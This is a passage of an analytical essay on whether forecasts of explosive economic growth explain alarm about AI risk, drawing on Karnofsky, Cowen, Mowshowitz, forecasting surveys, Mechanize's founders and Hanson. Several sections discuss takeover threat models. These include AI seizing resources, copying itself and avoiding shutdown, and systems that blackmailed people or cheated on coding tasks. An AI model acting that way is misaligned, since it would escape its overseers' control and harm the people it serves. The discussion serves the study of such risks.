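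Karnofsky also considers a reader who thinks all this will take 500 years, or 100,000. He thinks that reader should still regard our time as extraordinary, because the difference is too small to see on a chart of the galaxy's history. But he grants that this reader has less reason for urgency. Growth matters most to his argument here, because explosive growth this century would turn a question about the distant future into one for people working today.

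A reader could accept the series' claims about growth and still look forward to the transition. Karnofsky says it is very unclear whether the transition would be good or bad. A guest post makes the separate argument for danger by explaining why today's methods of training AI might produce systems with the wrong aims.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky concedes that his series did not show how AI would get past bottlenecks, even if people did only 1% of scientific work. But he thinks AI systems could multiply their own energy and materials through a small set of activities: making ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. This could happen even if much of the ordinary economy carried on at its usual pace. Misaligned AI might then control dangerous amounts of energy and materials.

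This reply greatly weakens the link between danger and GDP, because an economy can grow slowly overall while one part of it expands very fast. It does less to answer Eli Dourado's point about legal and social obstacles. Neighbours and regulators are especially good at delaying mines, factories and power stations, and an AI system would need a way around them before the loop could start.

### Which steps need explosive growth

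Together, these writings suggest an argument that leads from AI's abilities to a loss of human control, and only one of its steps requires the whole economy to grow explosively.

| Step | Does it need explosive growth? | What else would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most people's work, including research | No | Capable AI |
| The world changes very fast | Yes, if the change is to reach the whole economy | Fast progress in AI, computing and robots, for a narrower change |
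| People have little time to correct mistakes | No | AI that improves faster than people learn to test and control it |
| Some AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended | No | Training methods that fail without anyone noticing |
| Those systems take control from people | No | Access to enough computers, money, factories or weapons |

Short versions of the argument often leave out the fourth step, although the argument depends mostly on it. A fast-growing economy run by AI systems that reliably did what people wanted would still have many problems, but those systems would not take over.

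Slow growth could still make people safer. If banks, armies and power companies hand over little of their work to AI, a system with bad aims has fewer things to seize. If a power station takes four years to approve, a hostile AI that needed one would face the same delay. An argument for calm based on Cowen's growth forecast should probably take this form. But an AI system able to break into computers doesn't need their owners to adopt it. AI companies are also the first to rely on AI for their most important work, and they have adopted it quickly.

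Slow growth could also make people less safe. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be impossible to miss. Christiano expected somewhat weaker AI to transform the world before the most powerful systems arrived, and thought that by then nearly everyone would be alarmed. But people would not get this warning if bottlenecks kept output flat until AI no longer needed them.

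### Cowen's reasons for calm

Cowen spoke at length about AI danger in a December 2022 talk on effective altruism for the University of St Andrews. He praised the movement, especially for the talented young people it attracts, and said he fully supported its work on malaria and pandemics. He disagreed with it about existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

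One reason was that he considered war, above all nuclear war, a greater risk than AI. He thought the chance of a major nuclear war in any single year was very small, but stressed that the risk accumulates over time. A risk of 0.2% a year, for instance, adds up to about 86% over a thousand years. Cowen therefore doubted that civilisation would last long enough to settle the galaxy, and said that calculations about trillions of future people reminded him of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. He is not optimistic about catastrophes in general. He and Karnofsky disagree here over how much the very distant future should count, and no growth forecast for this century would settle that.

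Cowen also said he could see the case for stopping AI if somebody had a magic wand that worked on every country at once. But he thought the real choice was whether the United States or China came first, and he wanted the United States to win.

He doubted that work on alignment, the effort to give AI the aims its developers intend, would help much. He argued that even if researchers aligned 97% of powerful systems, the other 3% could copy themselves and take over. This is an odd argument for going "full steam ahead", since a listener who believed it would have reason to be more frightened of AI.

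In an interview with *The Point* before GPT-4's release in March 2023, he gave a simpler reason. He said he had never believed that AI would rise up and destroy the world, because he saw no evidence for it. AI didn't think, he said, and it didn't act on the physical world in a way that would let it do so.

His best-known statement is an essay that he published on Marginal Revolution in March 2023 and that The Free Press reprinted in May. Cowen (2023) claims that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble outside history, with American dominance, physical safety, and no truly radical change in technology. He writes that AI will bring radical technological change, and that the period of American dominance and safety may be ending too. He expects upheaval that will panic many people, but he thinks the good will considerably outweigh the bad.

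Cowen considers AI a radical technology, but he is calm about it because he thinks nobody can foresee where such a technology leads. Nobody who saw the first printing presses could foresee that they would bring the scientific revolution but also, Cowen suggests, the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He would still accept the press without hesitation. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely. He adds that destruction is much easier to describe than the way a society holds together, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

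Cowen then considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the quiet period is ending with or without AI, so America might as well get something in return, such as cheap intelligence and a longer lead over China. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports constructive work on alignment and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

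This reasoning does not depend on slow growth. Cowen gave his first estimate of AI's effect on growth five months later. He may already have had a similar estimate in mind, but if he had wanted to reassure readers with slow growth, he would probably not have told them that they were about to re-enter history.

The two positions are also in tension. If no one can predict even the medium-term results of a radical technology, it is hard to see how Cowen can predict that growth will rise to 2.5% and not to 10%. His best defence is probably that total output is steadier than anything else about a society. For example, the world economy was still growing by only about 0.3% a year in 1600, a century and a half after Gutenberg. Yet Cowen himself says those years led to terrible wars. The printing press, his favourite comparison, therefore suggests that slow growth offers little protection against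 disaster.

### The replies to Cowen

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, answered the essay almost line by line. He is a useful critic because he shares much of Cowen's outlook. He wants more economic growth, more building and less regulation, and he considered the risks from GPT-4 itself acceptable. He says he would nearly always side with Cowen if the invention were an ordinary tool.

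Mowshowitz's main objection is that AI is more than a tool. He argues that people are creating something that will be more intelligent than they are, work faster and be able to copy itself, and that someone will certainly give it ambitious goals. Whatever those goals are, an AI system could pursue them better by taking control. He thinks one can predict this without knowing the details, just as an observer at the discovery of fire might have predicted that humans would come to dominate the other animals. He points out that in the Greek myth, the gods forbade fire to humans for roughly that reason.

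He also argues that uncertainty is no reason for calm. Each particular disaster may be unlikely, but if there are a hundred possible disasters, each with a probability of 0.3%, and at most one of them can happen, the chance of a disaster is 30%. Scott Alexander, another widely read blogger, called Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which means concluding that things will be fine because nobody knows what will happen.

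This objection is logically sound. Radical agnosticism can lower the confidence of someone who is certain of doom, but it should also raise the worries of someone who is certain of safety. Mowshowitz is less convincing when he claims that most possible futures with very powerful AI are bad and that the few good ones are hard to reach. That might be true if the future were a random arrangement of matter, but developers train AI systems on human writing and test them before release, so the systems they build are not a random sample of possible minds. Judging how much this helps requires arguing about AI itself, which Cowen advises against in his essay.

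Mowshowitz used made-up numbers to show what an honest version of Cowen's case about China would look like. In his example, humanity had a 50% chance of dying if America built the most powerful AI and a 75% chance if China did. America might then be right to go first, but nobody should talk as though the 50% were close to zero. He was not convinced that an agreement with China was impossible, or that China could make much progress without copying American work.

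Neither man brought growth rates into this exchange. They disagreed about whether anyone can usefully predict the consequences of intelligence greater than our own.

### Dourado and Crawford

Dourado's January 2023 essay comes closer to treating slow change as reassuring, but it is about productivity. He expected AI to transform the production of text, pictures and video but add little to economic output, because media make up perhaps 2% of the world economy. As an example of how such forecasts can fail, he recalled streaming a clip of a surfer over a dial-up modem as a teenager, at about one frame a second, and deciding that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he would have been right to say that it would add little to economic growth. By the same reasoning, AI could become far more capable than he expected without making his growth forecast wrong, so the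 forecast isn't evidence of how dangerous a very capable system would be.

At least one effective altruist who found the essay persuasive became more worried about a sudden change. This reader reasoned that if housing rules and clinical trials hold back AI's economic effects, AI may do little to the economy until it is able to take over the world. Another reader objected that slow growth in output doesn't show how quickly AI's abilities are improving, and that they could still improve gradually. That is correct, but the lack of warning remains a problem, because most people will notice an economic boom sooner than rising scores on AI tests.

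In March 2023, Jason Crawford wrote that he expected both extraordinary benefits and extraordinary risks from AI. He explained the risks by comparing AI to buggy software, a complex system that fails in unexpected ways, an agent whose interests differ from its employer's, and a far more advanced species. None of these comparisons depends on how fast the economy grows. His 2024 history of slow transitions is about adoption, and an agent with the wrong aims could cause trouble well before most factories had adopted it.

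Among writers who doubt explosive growth, Matt Clancy most explicitly connected growth forecasts to the argument about AI danger, suggesting that intelligence alone may have less power to change the world than people expect.

### From the open letters to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The March letter asked whether people should automate away all jobs and risk losing control of civilisation, but neither text contained a growth forecast. Many signatories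 had no connection with Open Philanthropy's research on growth, so that research can't have been necessary for alarm.

Within effective altruism, the most important change was in the forecast dates for transformative AI. Cotra had already moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. An earlier date brings forward both the expected boom and the expected danger, since both depend on when capable AI arrives. Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy in 2023 to work on AI safety himself. By August 2025 he was working at Anthropic, according to Podcasts Distilled's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025).

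Mowshowitz has become more urgent, though not more despairing. On 19 November 2026, he wrote in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that superintelligent AI researchers, or AI systems able to overthrow governments, might arrive within a year if trends continued, but might not. A week later, in *AI #196*, he gave thanks that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". His reasons are the speed of AI's progress and the number of people now trying to prevent a disaster.

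Cowen came to think AI was more capable, but he stayed calm about it. In Conversations with Tyler (2025), recorded late that year, he said he had called OpenAI's o3 model artificial general intelligence, perhaps tongue in cheek but also in earnest. He thought it largely true that the model was as good as human experts, although it couldn't do every job. Less than three years earlier, he had given AI's inability to think as a reason not to fear it, but he now had other reasons.

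In the same conversation he complained that people who worry about AI had not built up a peer-reviewed literature, as climate scientists had. He said peer-reviewed research had confirmed that the planet was warming but had given much weaker support to the claim that the costs were rising. He had offered to referee papers on AI risk for free. He also argued that the burden of proof was on those who worry about AI, because market prices didn't reflect what they claimed and most superforecasters disagreed with them.

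The demand for peer review is fair, and Open Philanthropy had sought similar scrutiny for Davidson's report on growth. But a lack of peer-reviewed research is a reason to be unsure about a danger and can't show that the danger is small.

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen argued that people who expect doom should in some way bet against the market, for example by buying put options, which pay out when prices fall. He added that they have even more reason to buy if they believe markets are bad at pricing distant risks. He did not accept their investments in rising shares as evidence, because a person can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares.

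In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Yglesias (2026) answered that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish. They had told him to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which earned him a good return. Such bets can also lose money. Cowen mentions in The Free Press that an AI hedge fund called Situational Awareness lost $35 billion in two weeks in July.

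An investor might expect AI companies to become enormously profitable in the early 2030s and also fear that one of their systems will then kill everybody without warning. Put options would lose money throughout the boom and, like a bet on higher interest rates, would pay off only if other investors panicked before the catastrophe. Refusing to buy them is therefore poor evidence that people don't believe their own warnings, especially if they also expect explosive growth.

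One of Cowen's arguments has hardly changed since the St Andrews talk. The summary of his March 2026 column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* warns that the government may be tempted to slow AI but that America's enemies won't. In the summer he wrote that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI's advance. The worries he raised in his New York keynote in May were about adjustment, which is a different problem from extinction. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, and that he thinks the people with most to lose include Manhattan lawyers and strategy consultants. Slow diffusion would ease the adjustment by giving them time to find other work.

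In September, his co-blogger Alex Tabarrok (2026) posted a more dramatic view in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that the Singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology driven by AI, has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. Someone who expects slow diffusion could agree with both observations. Tabarrok's title suggests that he took the terrors seriously, but posting the statement doesn't mean he shares Aaronson's alarm.

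Borretti, a blogger with no obvious tie to either community, is a clearer case of someone whose views on economics and danger changed together. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) describes a change from general optimism about AI to extreme concern, and it lists economics first, ahead of alignment and control. Borretti had held the familiar belief that automation is good because machines have taken over 99% of the jobs people did in 1790 without causing mass unemployment. The order of an essay is weak evidence of what persuaded its author, but this order is consistent with the idea that doubts about AI's economic effects can lead to fear of AI itself.

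## What forecasting surveys reveal about the disagreement

One blogger's change of mind can't show whether growth forecasts and alarm usually go together. Testing that requires asking the same people about both. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future and whether they can persuade one another, asked superforecasters and AI experts about both in 2022. In 2023 it brought a smaller group together to find out why they disagreed about AI's dangers, and it later asked economists how they expected AI to affect growth.

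### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global threats, including about 30 AI experts. Over four months they made forecasts, debated them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. Nobody could yet check forecasts for 2100, so for distant dates the institute rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say, which gave everyone a reason to learn the other side's arguments.

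One question was how likely world output was to exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. That is half the growth rate in the usual definition of explosive growth. In his August 2026 essay for Asterisk, Clancy reports that the median superforecaster began at 5% and ended at 2.5%, while the median AI expert stayed at 25%. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, puts the superforecasters' final figure at 2.75%.

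The 25% figure is less reliable than it looks because, according to Hadshar's table, it comes from just five AI experts. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts answered the same question, and their median was 5%, compared with 3% for the superforecasters. The survey had more experts, but they had no reward for accuracy, and the five had debated the question for months, so neither figure is clearly better.

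The survey's 23 AI experts also gave "transformative AI" a 15% chance by 2070, but gave a year of growth above 15% only a 5% chance by 2100. These forecasts are inconsistent, because the institute had defined transformative AI as a year of growth above 15%, and anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts seem to have responded to the label more than to its definition, which is a reason to distrust any single estimate of the chance of explosive growth.

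The table shows the growth forecasts beside the estimates of disaster in Hadshar's companion post on AI risk. Extinction here includes a fall in world population to below 5,000.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| A year of growth above 15% by 2100 (tournament) | 2.75% | 25% |
| The same (survey afterwards) | 3% | 5% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
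| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AI can replace human labour by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, if growth exceeds 15% in some year by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

In the tournament, AI experts thought a boom was nine times as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction eight times as likely, as one would expect if growth forecasts drove alarm. In the survey, the experts' estimates for growth were less than twice as high as the superforecasters', but respondents' estimates of extinction risk still differed by a factor of about nine.

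The last two rows are a better test of whether different growth forecasts explain the different levels of alarm. If they do, the groups should agree once both assume a boom. Their estimates are closer, but the experts' is still three times as high. Even this narrowing may not be real, because the survey asked about extinction from any cause, and the superforecasters had already put that risk at 1% by 2100 without assuming a boom.

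The answers also give a rough idea of how much of the extinction risk participants connected with a boom. The AI experts gave a 15% chance of a boom by 2070 and a 3% chance of extinction if it came, which multiply to 0.45%. That is less than a quarter of the 2% risk of extinction from AI that this group had given in the tournament. For the superforecasters, the share is about a sixth. The same calculation for AI that can replace human labour, rather than for a boom, gives a share of nearly 60% in both groups. Multiplying medians is crude, and some of the remaining risk lies after 2070, but the participants' fears seem to have depended much more on AI's abilities than on its effect on output.

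The superforecasters still thought AI risk worth addressing, though they gave it a low probability. Hadshar reports that when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### How the early forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The experts had given AI systems an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the superforecasters 2.3%, before AI systems did so in July 2025. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

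Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed more expensive than either group had predicted. Cowen and Dourado describe the same combination of software improving faster than expected and heavy equipment spreading more slowly, though two green technologies are weak evidence for a general rule.

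The superforecasters' record on AI is a reason to expect very capable systems sooner than they did. It doesn't discredit their low estimates of extinction risk, because the institute found no link between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and a simple rule that extended past trends was more accurate than the typical member of either group.

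### Twenty-two people and eight weeks of argument

Perhaps the two sides hadn't persuaded each other because they had dozens of other questions to discuss. So for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people debate only AI in April and May 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

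Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. During the study, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4.

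Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for the specific disagreements behind the gap. They collected questions that would mostly be settled by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how high the risk would be if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers then calculated how much learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant.

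Suppose Anna puts the risk at 20% and Ben puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 points. Anna thinks AI will probably learn by 2030 to copy itself and avoid shutdown. She will raise her estimate to 24% if it does and lower it to 4% if it doesn't. Ben doubts that it will, and would move to 6.4% if it does and 0.4% if it doesn't. The gap therefore shrinks to 17.6 points if AI learns to do this and to 3.6 if it doesn't. The gap would stay the same if they agreed about the question or if neither thought its answer was relevant to the risk.

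The best real question was very similar. It asked whether METR or a comparable group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce a gap of 22.7 points by 1.2, or about 5%. Neither AI's near-term economic effects nor progress in many of its abilities seemed to be an important source of disagreement. No question about growth can have closed more than about 5% of the gap, because the METR question closed the most.

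This is direct evidence that different expectations for growth by 2030 do not explain the two groups' disagreement about danger. It provides little evidence about growth in the 2040s or later, when many people who take explosive growth seriously expect it to start.

### Slow change and the sceptics' calm

Views about the longer run mattered more. The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of the gap to disagreement about four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Only the first is mainly about speed, though a slower transition would give society longer to respond.

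The groups disagreed sharply about speed. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks to keep needing people, and some thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. Cowen and Clancy give similar reasons for predicting slow growth.

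The sceptics were also much less calm about the distant future than about this century. They gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Much of the disagreement about this century is therefore about timing. This is the institute's strongest evidence linking calm about AI to an expectation of slow diffusion, but it concerns a general belief that the world changes slowly, not just a belief about GDP.

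The groups also reasoned differently. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. Clancy has the same doubt about both growth models and arguments about AI danger. A commenter on the institute's post objected that this is a real difference in outlook only if the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects, which the project didn't test.

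Each side had 11 people, so a few different recruits could have changed these medians substantially. The institute also chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how divided AI experts are in general.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

The 2026 survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* has a larger sample, though its main questions leave out catastrophe. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part. They took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and region.

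Participants chose among three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The researchers reminded participants that regulation or habit could still delay the use of AI.

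The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The table shows median forecasts of the American economy's average growth over the five years before each date.

| | 2030 | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050 | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

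The figures in the rapid columns are surprisingly low. Davidson and Besiroglu think machines that can do most mental and physical work as cheaply as people could cause explosive growth. When economists were told to assume such machines by 2030, the median economist added one percentage point to their growth forecast for 2050. Even the median upper estimate, which economists thought growth had only a 10% chance of exceeding, was 7%.

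The institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists the reasons economists gave for their forecasts. Many belong to the usual case for slow diffusion, such as the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity. Others have little to do with AI, such as an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration, which could cancel out part of the gain. Some economists also mentioned unrest, war or existential risk from AI as possible drags on GDP, so a modest average forecast from them includes some very bad outcomes.

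The survey's design may have lowered the forecasts. Participants saw charts of past growth while they answered, and the researchers suspect that participants kept their forecasts too close to those figures. Someone who has just seen fifty years of growth between roughly 1% and 5% may hesitate to forecast 20%.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham had concluded from his collection of forecasts that people disagree much more about how good AI will become than about what good AI would do to the economy. The 2026 survey tested this on its own data and reached the opposite conclusion.

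The researchers pooled the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 and measured their variance, or how widely they were spread. Some of the spread came from each economist's own uncertainty, since most gave a range, and some from differences between economists. The researchers then separated uncertainty about AI's progress from uncertainty about how fast the economy would grow for a given amount of progress.

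| Share of the total spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Differences between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, for a given amount of AI progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| How far AI progresses | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Nearly all the disagreement, 16.1 out of 16.4 points, is about what AI will do to growth. The forecasts for 2050 give almost the same result. The left-hand column shows that the economists' individual uncertainty is much greater than the disagreement among them.

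The 0.3% is so small partly because economists expect even rapid AI progress to raise growth only slightly. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Since the scenario raises their median growth forecast for 2030 by only 0.8 percentage points, a 13-point difference in its probability changes the overall forecast by about 0.1 points. If they expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same difference would change the forecast by more than 3.5 points.

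The calculation therefore explains why economists disagree with one another. It is weaker evidence about why they disagree with people like Dario Amodei, and the researchers admit that their sample may not include the most extreme views in the industry. Cunningham compared economists with people who hold such views, so his conclusion could be right about that disagreement.

The method also has weaknesses. Two people who assume the rapid scenario may picture robots of very different quality, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think this had little effect, because participants' written explanations suggest they read the scenarios similarly. The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides disagreement about which of them is more likely. But median growth in those two differs by only 0.6 points, so this disagreement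 could account for roughly a tenth of the 16.1%.

Forecasts from a separate panel run by the institute also support the main finding. In February 2026, its members gave rapid progress a higher probability than the survey's participants had, but their economic forecasts were about the same. Similarly, Cowen has come to think more highly of AI since 2023 but has not changed his estimate of half a percentage point.

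### Do starting beliefs decide?

Clancy argues in Asterisk that weak arguments leave people close to the beliefs they started with, which could explain why people have changed their minds so little. One of his examples is Jones and Tonetti's model, whose results depend on which assumptions a reader accepts.

In the tournament, for example, a superforecaster's probability of 2.75% means odds of about 1 to 35, and an AI expert's 25% means odds of 1 to 3. An argument that should double the odds would take the superforecaster to about 5% and the expert to 40%. Both would have learned the same thing from it but would still be far apart. To take the superforecaster to 25%, an argument would have to multiply the odds by about 12, and it is hard to think of one that strong in this dispute.

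The 2023 project fits this account well. Its participants could accurately summarise the other side's arguments but barely changed their own views, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. The 2026 survey also fits, since economists who had to assume extremely capable AI still reasoned from the precedents of electricity and the personal computer.

But loyalty to a group could produce the same results. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side would learn a great deal from whether its own peers had changed their minds by 2030. They think this is most likely because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information. If so, two communities that mostly read their own members' work could keep disagreeing even after good evidence appeared, because neither would hear of it from someone it trusts.

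AI Frontiers traces the gap in growth forecasts to three specific assumptions whose predictions people can already test. This more hopeful account may prove right about growth, but the 2023 project suggests that events before 2030 will settle much less of the disagreement about the risk of catastrophe, since even the best question closed only a twentieth of that gap.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to effective altruists and progress economists. The concerned group of 2023 came partly from effective altruism, but the institute never recruited a group from progress studies. Superforecasters share Cowen's respect for long-run averages, but they don't necessarily share his views on China, regulation or the value of technology. Most of the economists in the 2026 survey study AI, growth or innovation at universities, and nothing suggests many of them identify with progress studies.

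Evidence from AI itself has changed some minds. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) compares two rounds of the institute's panel survey. In the earlier one, the superforecasters' most common view was that AI would be the technology of the decade. By the eighth round, their most common view, held by 43%, was that it would most likely be the technology of the century. Among experts, the share with that view rose from 38% to 53%. The sceptics of 2023 had likewise said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. Starting beliefs may therefore determine people's views only while the evidence consists mainly of arguments.

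## People whose growth forecast does not predict their alarm

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave higher probabilities than the median superforecaster to both an economic boom and a catastrophe. We can't tell from group medians whether the same individuals held both views. Several well-known writers expect explosive growth but worry little about AI, or expect slow growth but worry a great deal. Few people would hold either combination of views if growth forecasts explained alarm.

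The table sorts people who have made public both their growth forecast and their level of alarm about AI. In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), the growth economist Jakub Growiec tells a seminar that he used to study growth on the principle of "the more, the better". He now sees huge growth potential in AI, but also a risk of takeover and human extinction.

| View of growth | Alarmed about AI | Much less alarmed |
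|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth is likely or a serious possibility | Holden Karnofsky, Jakub Growiec | Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Robin Hanson |
| Growth will probably stay modest for decades | Charles Jones | Tyler Cowen |

The people in the table were hand-picked, so it can't show how often particular growth forecasts and levels of alarm go together, and Karnofsky and Cowen may be far more typical than the others. The mixed cases still show what else a person has to believe before a growth forecast leads to alarm.

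### The founders of Mechanize

Besiroglu and Erdil, who wrote the main review of the arguments for explosive growth, later left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Critics told them this would destroy the world.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply by examining Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods will produce AI systems with alien preferences, which will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to evolution, arguing that just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would come to love ice cream, nobody can predict what a trained AI system will want once it is powerful.

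Barnett and his co-authors reject the comparison between evolution and AI training. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Training directly adjusts every connection in an AI system, much as experience changes a brain. Upbringing predicts people's values fairly well. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

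Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence AI systems that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and his co-authors reply that these are human vices, which suggests that AI systems pick up human motives rather than alien ones. They compare suspecting a friendly system of hiding its true aims to suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits of planning to poison the office. In their view, both are possible, but nobody should believe either without specific evidence.

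Barnett and his co-authors' most important argument is that people make technologies safe by using them, noticing faults and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for AI because the first system able to kill everyone must already be safe. Barnett and his co-authors expect many stages between a powerless system and an all-powerful one. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in a position like that of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world.

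The reply to the evolution argument is strong. The point about human vices is less reassuring, since people with human motives have started wars. It is also not enough for bad behaviour to be rare. If an AI system did something dangerous once in a million tasks and carried out a billion tasks a day, it would do a thousand dangerous things a day. The case for gradual correction also depends on having enough time between stages. If automated research squeezed years of progress into months, as Chan and colleagues warn it could, developers would have far fewer chances to find and fix faults.

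Erdil and Besiroglu are calm partly because they doubt that this will happen soon. They told Patel that AI able to do everything people can was three decades away. But long timelines can't fully explain their calm. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected AI to transform the economy in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in 30 to 35, yet both signed the same essay.

Their review of explosive growth had listed AI that is too hard to control as one thing that could prevent the boom. Karnofsky would treat the same possibility as the boom's main danger. An employer who can't trust an AI system may refuse to use it, which would slow growth but harm nobody. The two readings differ on whether people will notice the problem before they give AI control of anything important.

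### Robin Hanson's long view

Robin Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University, as Cowen does, but expects far faster growth than anyone at Mechanize. In *AI Risk, Again*, a March 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicts that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months. Doubling every three months would make it 16 times as large in a year. Hanson thinks AI is the most likely cause of the transition.

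Hanson regards control of AI as a new case of an old problem. Managers never serve a company's owners perfectly, and generals sometimes overthrow governments. Large organisations are already "super-intelligences" compared with any individual, he argues, yet competition between them keeps the harm to everyone else tolerable. If managers now cost owners 5% of their profits and AI managers cost four times as much, the 20% loss would hardly matter in an economy that grew 16-fold in a year. Some AI ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each would be a small part of the economy.

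People worried about extinction usually imagine a different scenario, in which one small project finds a single breakthrough and quickly becomes stronger than the rest of the world combined. Hanson accepts that this is logically possible but thinks it is very unlike past experience. The biggest innovations in history, such as farming and industry, transformed large regions together. He also thinks a ten-year transition would leave plenty of time for ordinary testing.

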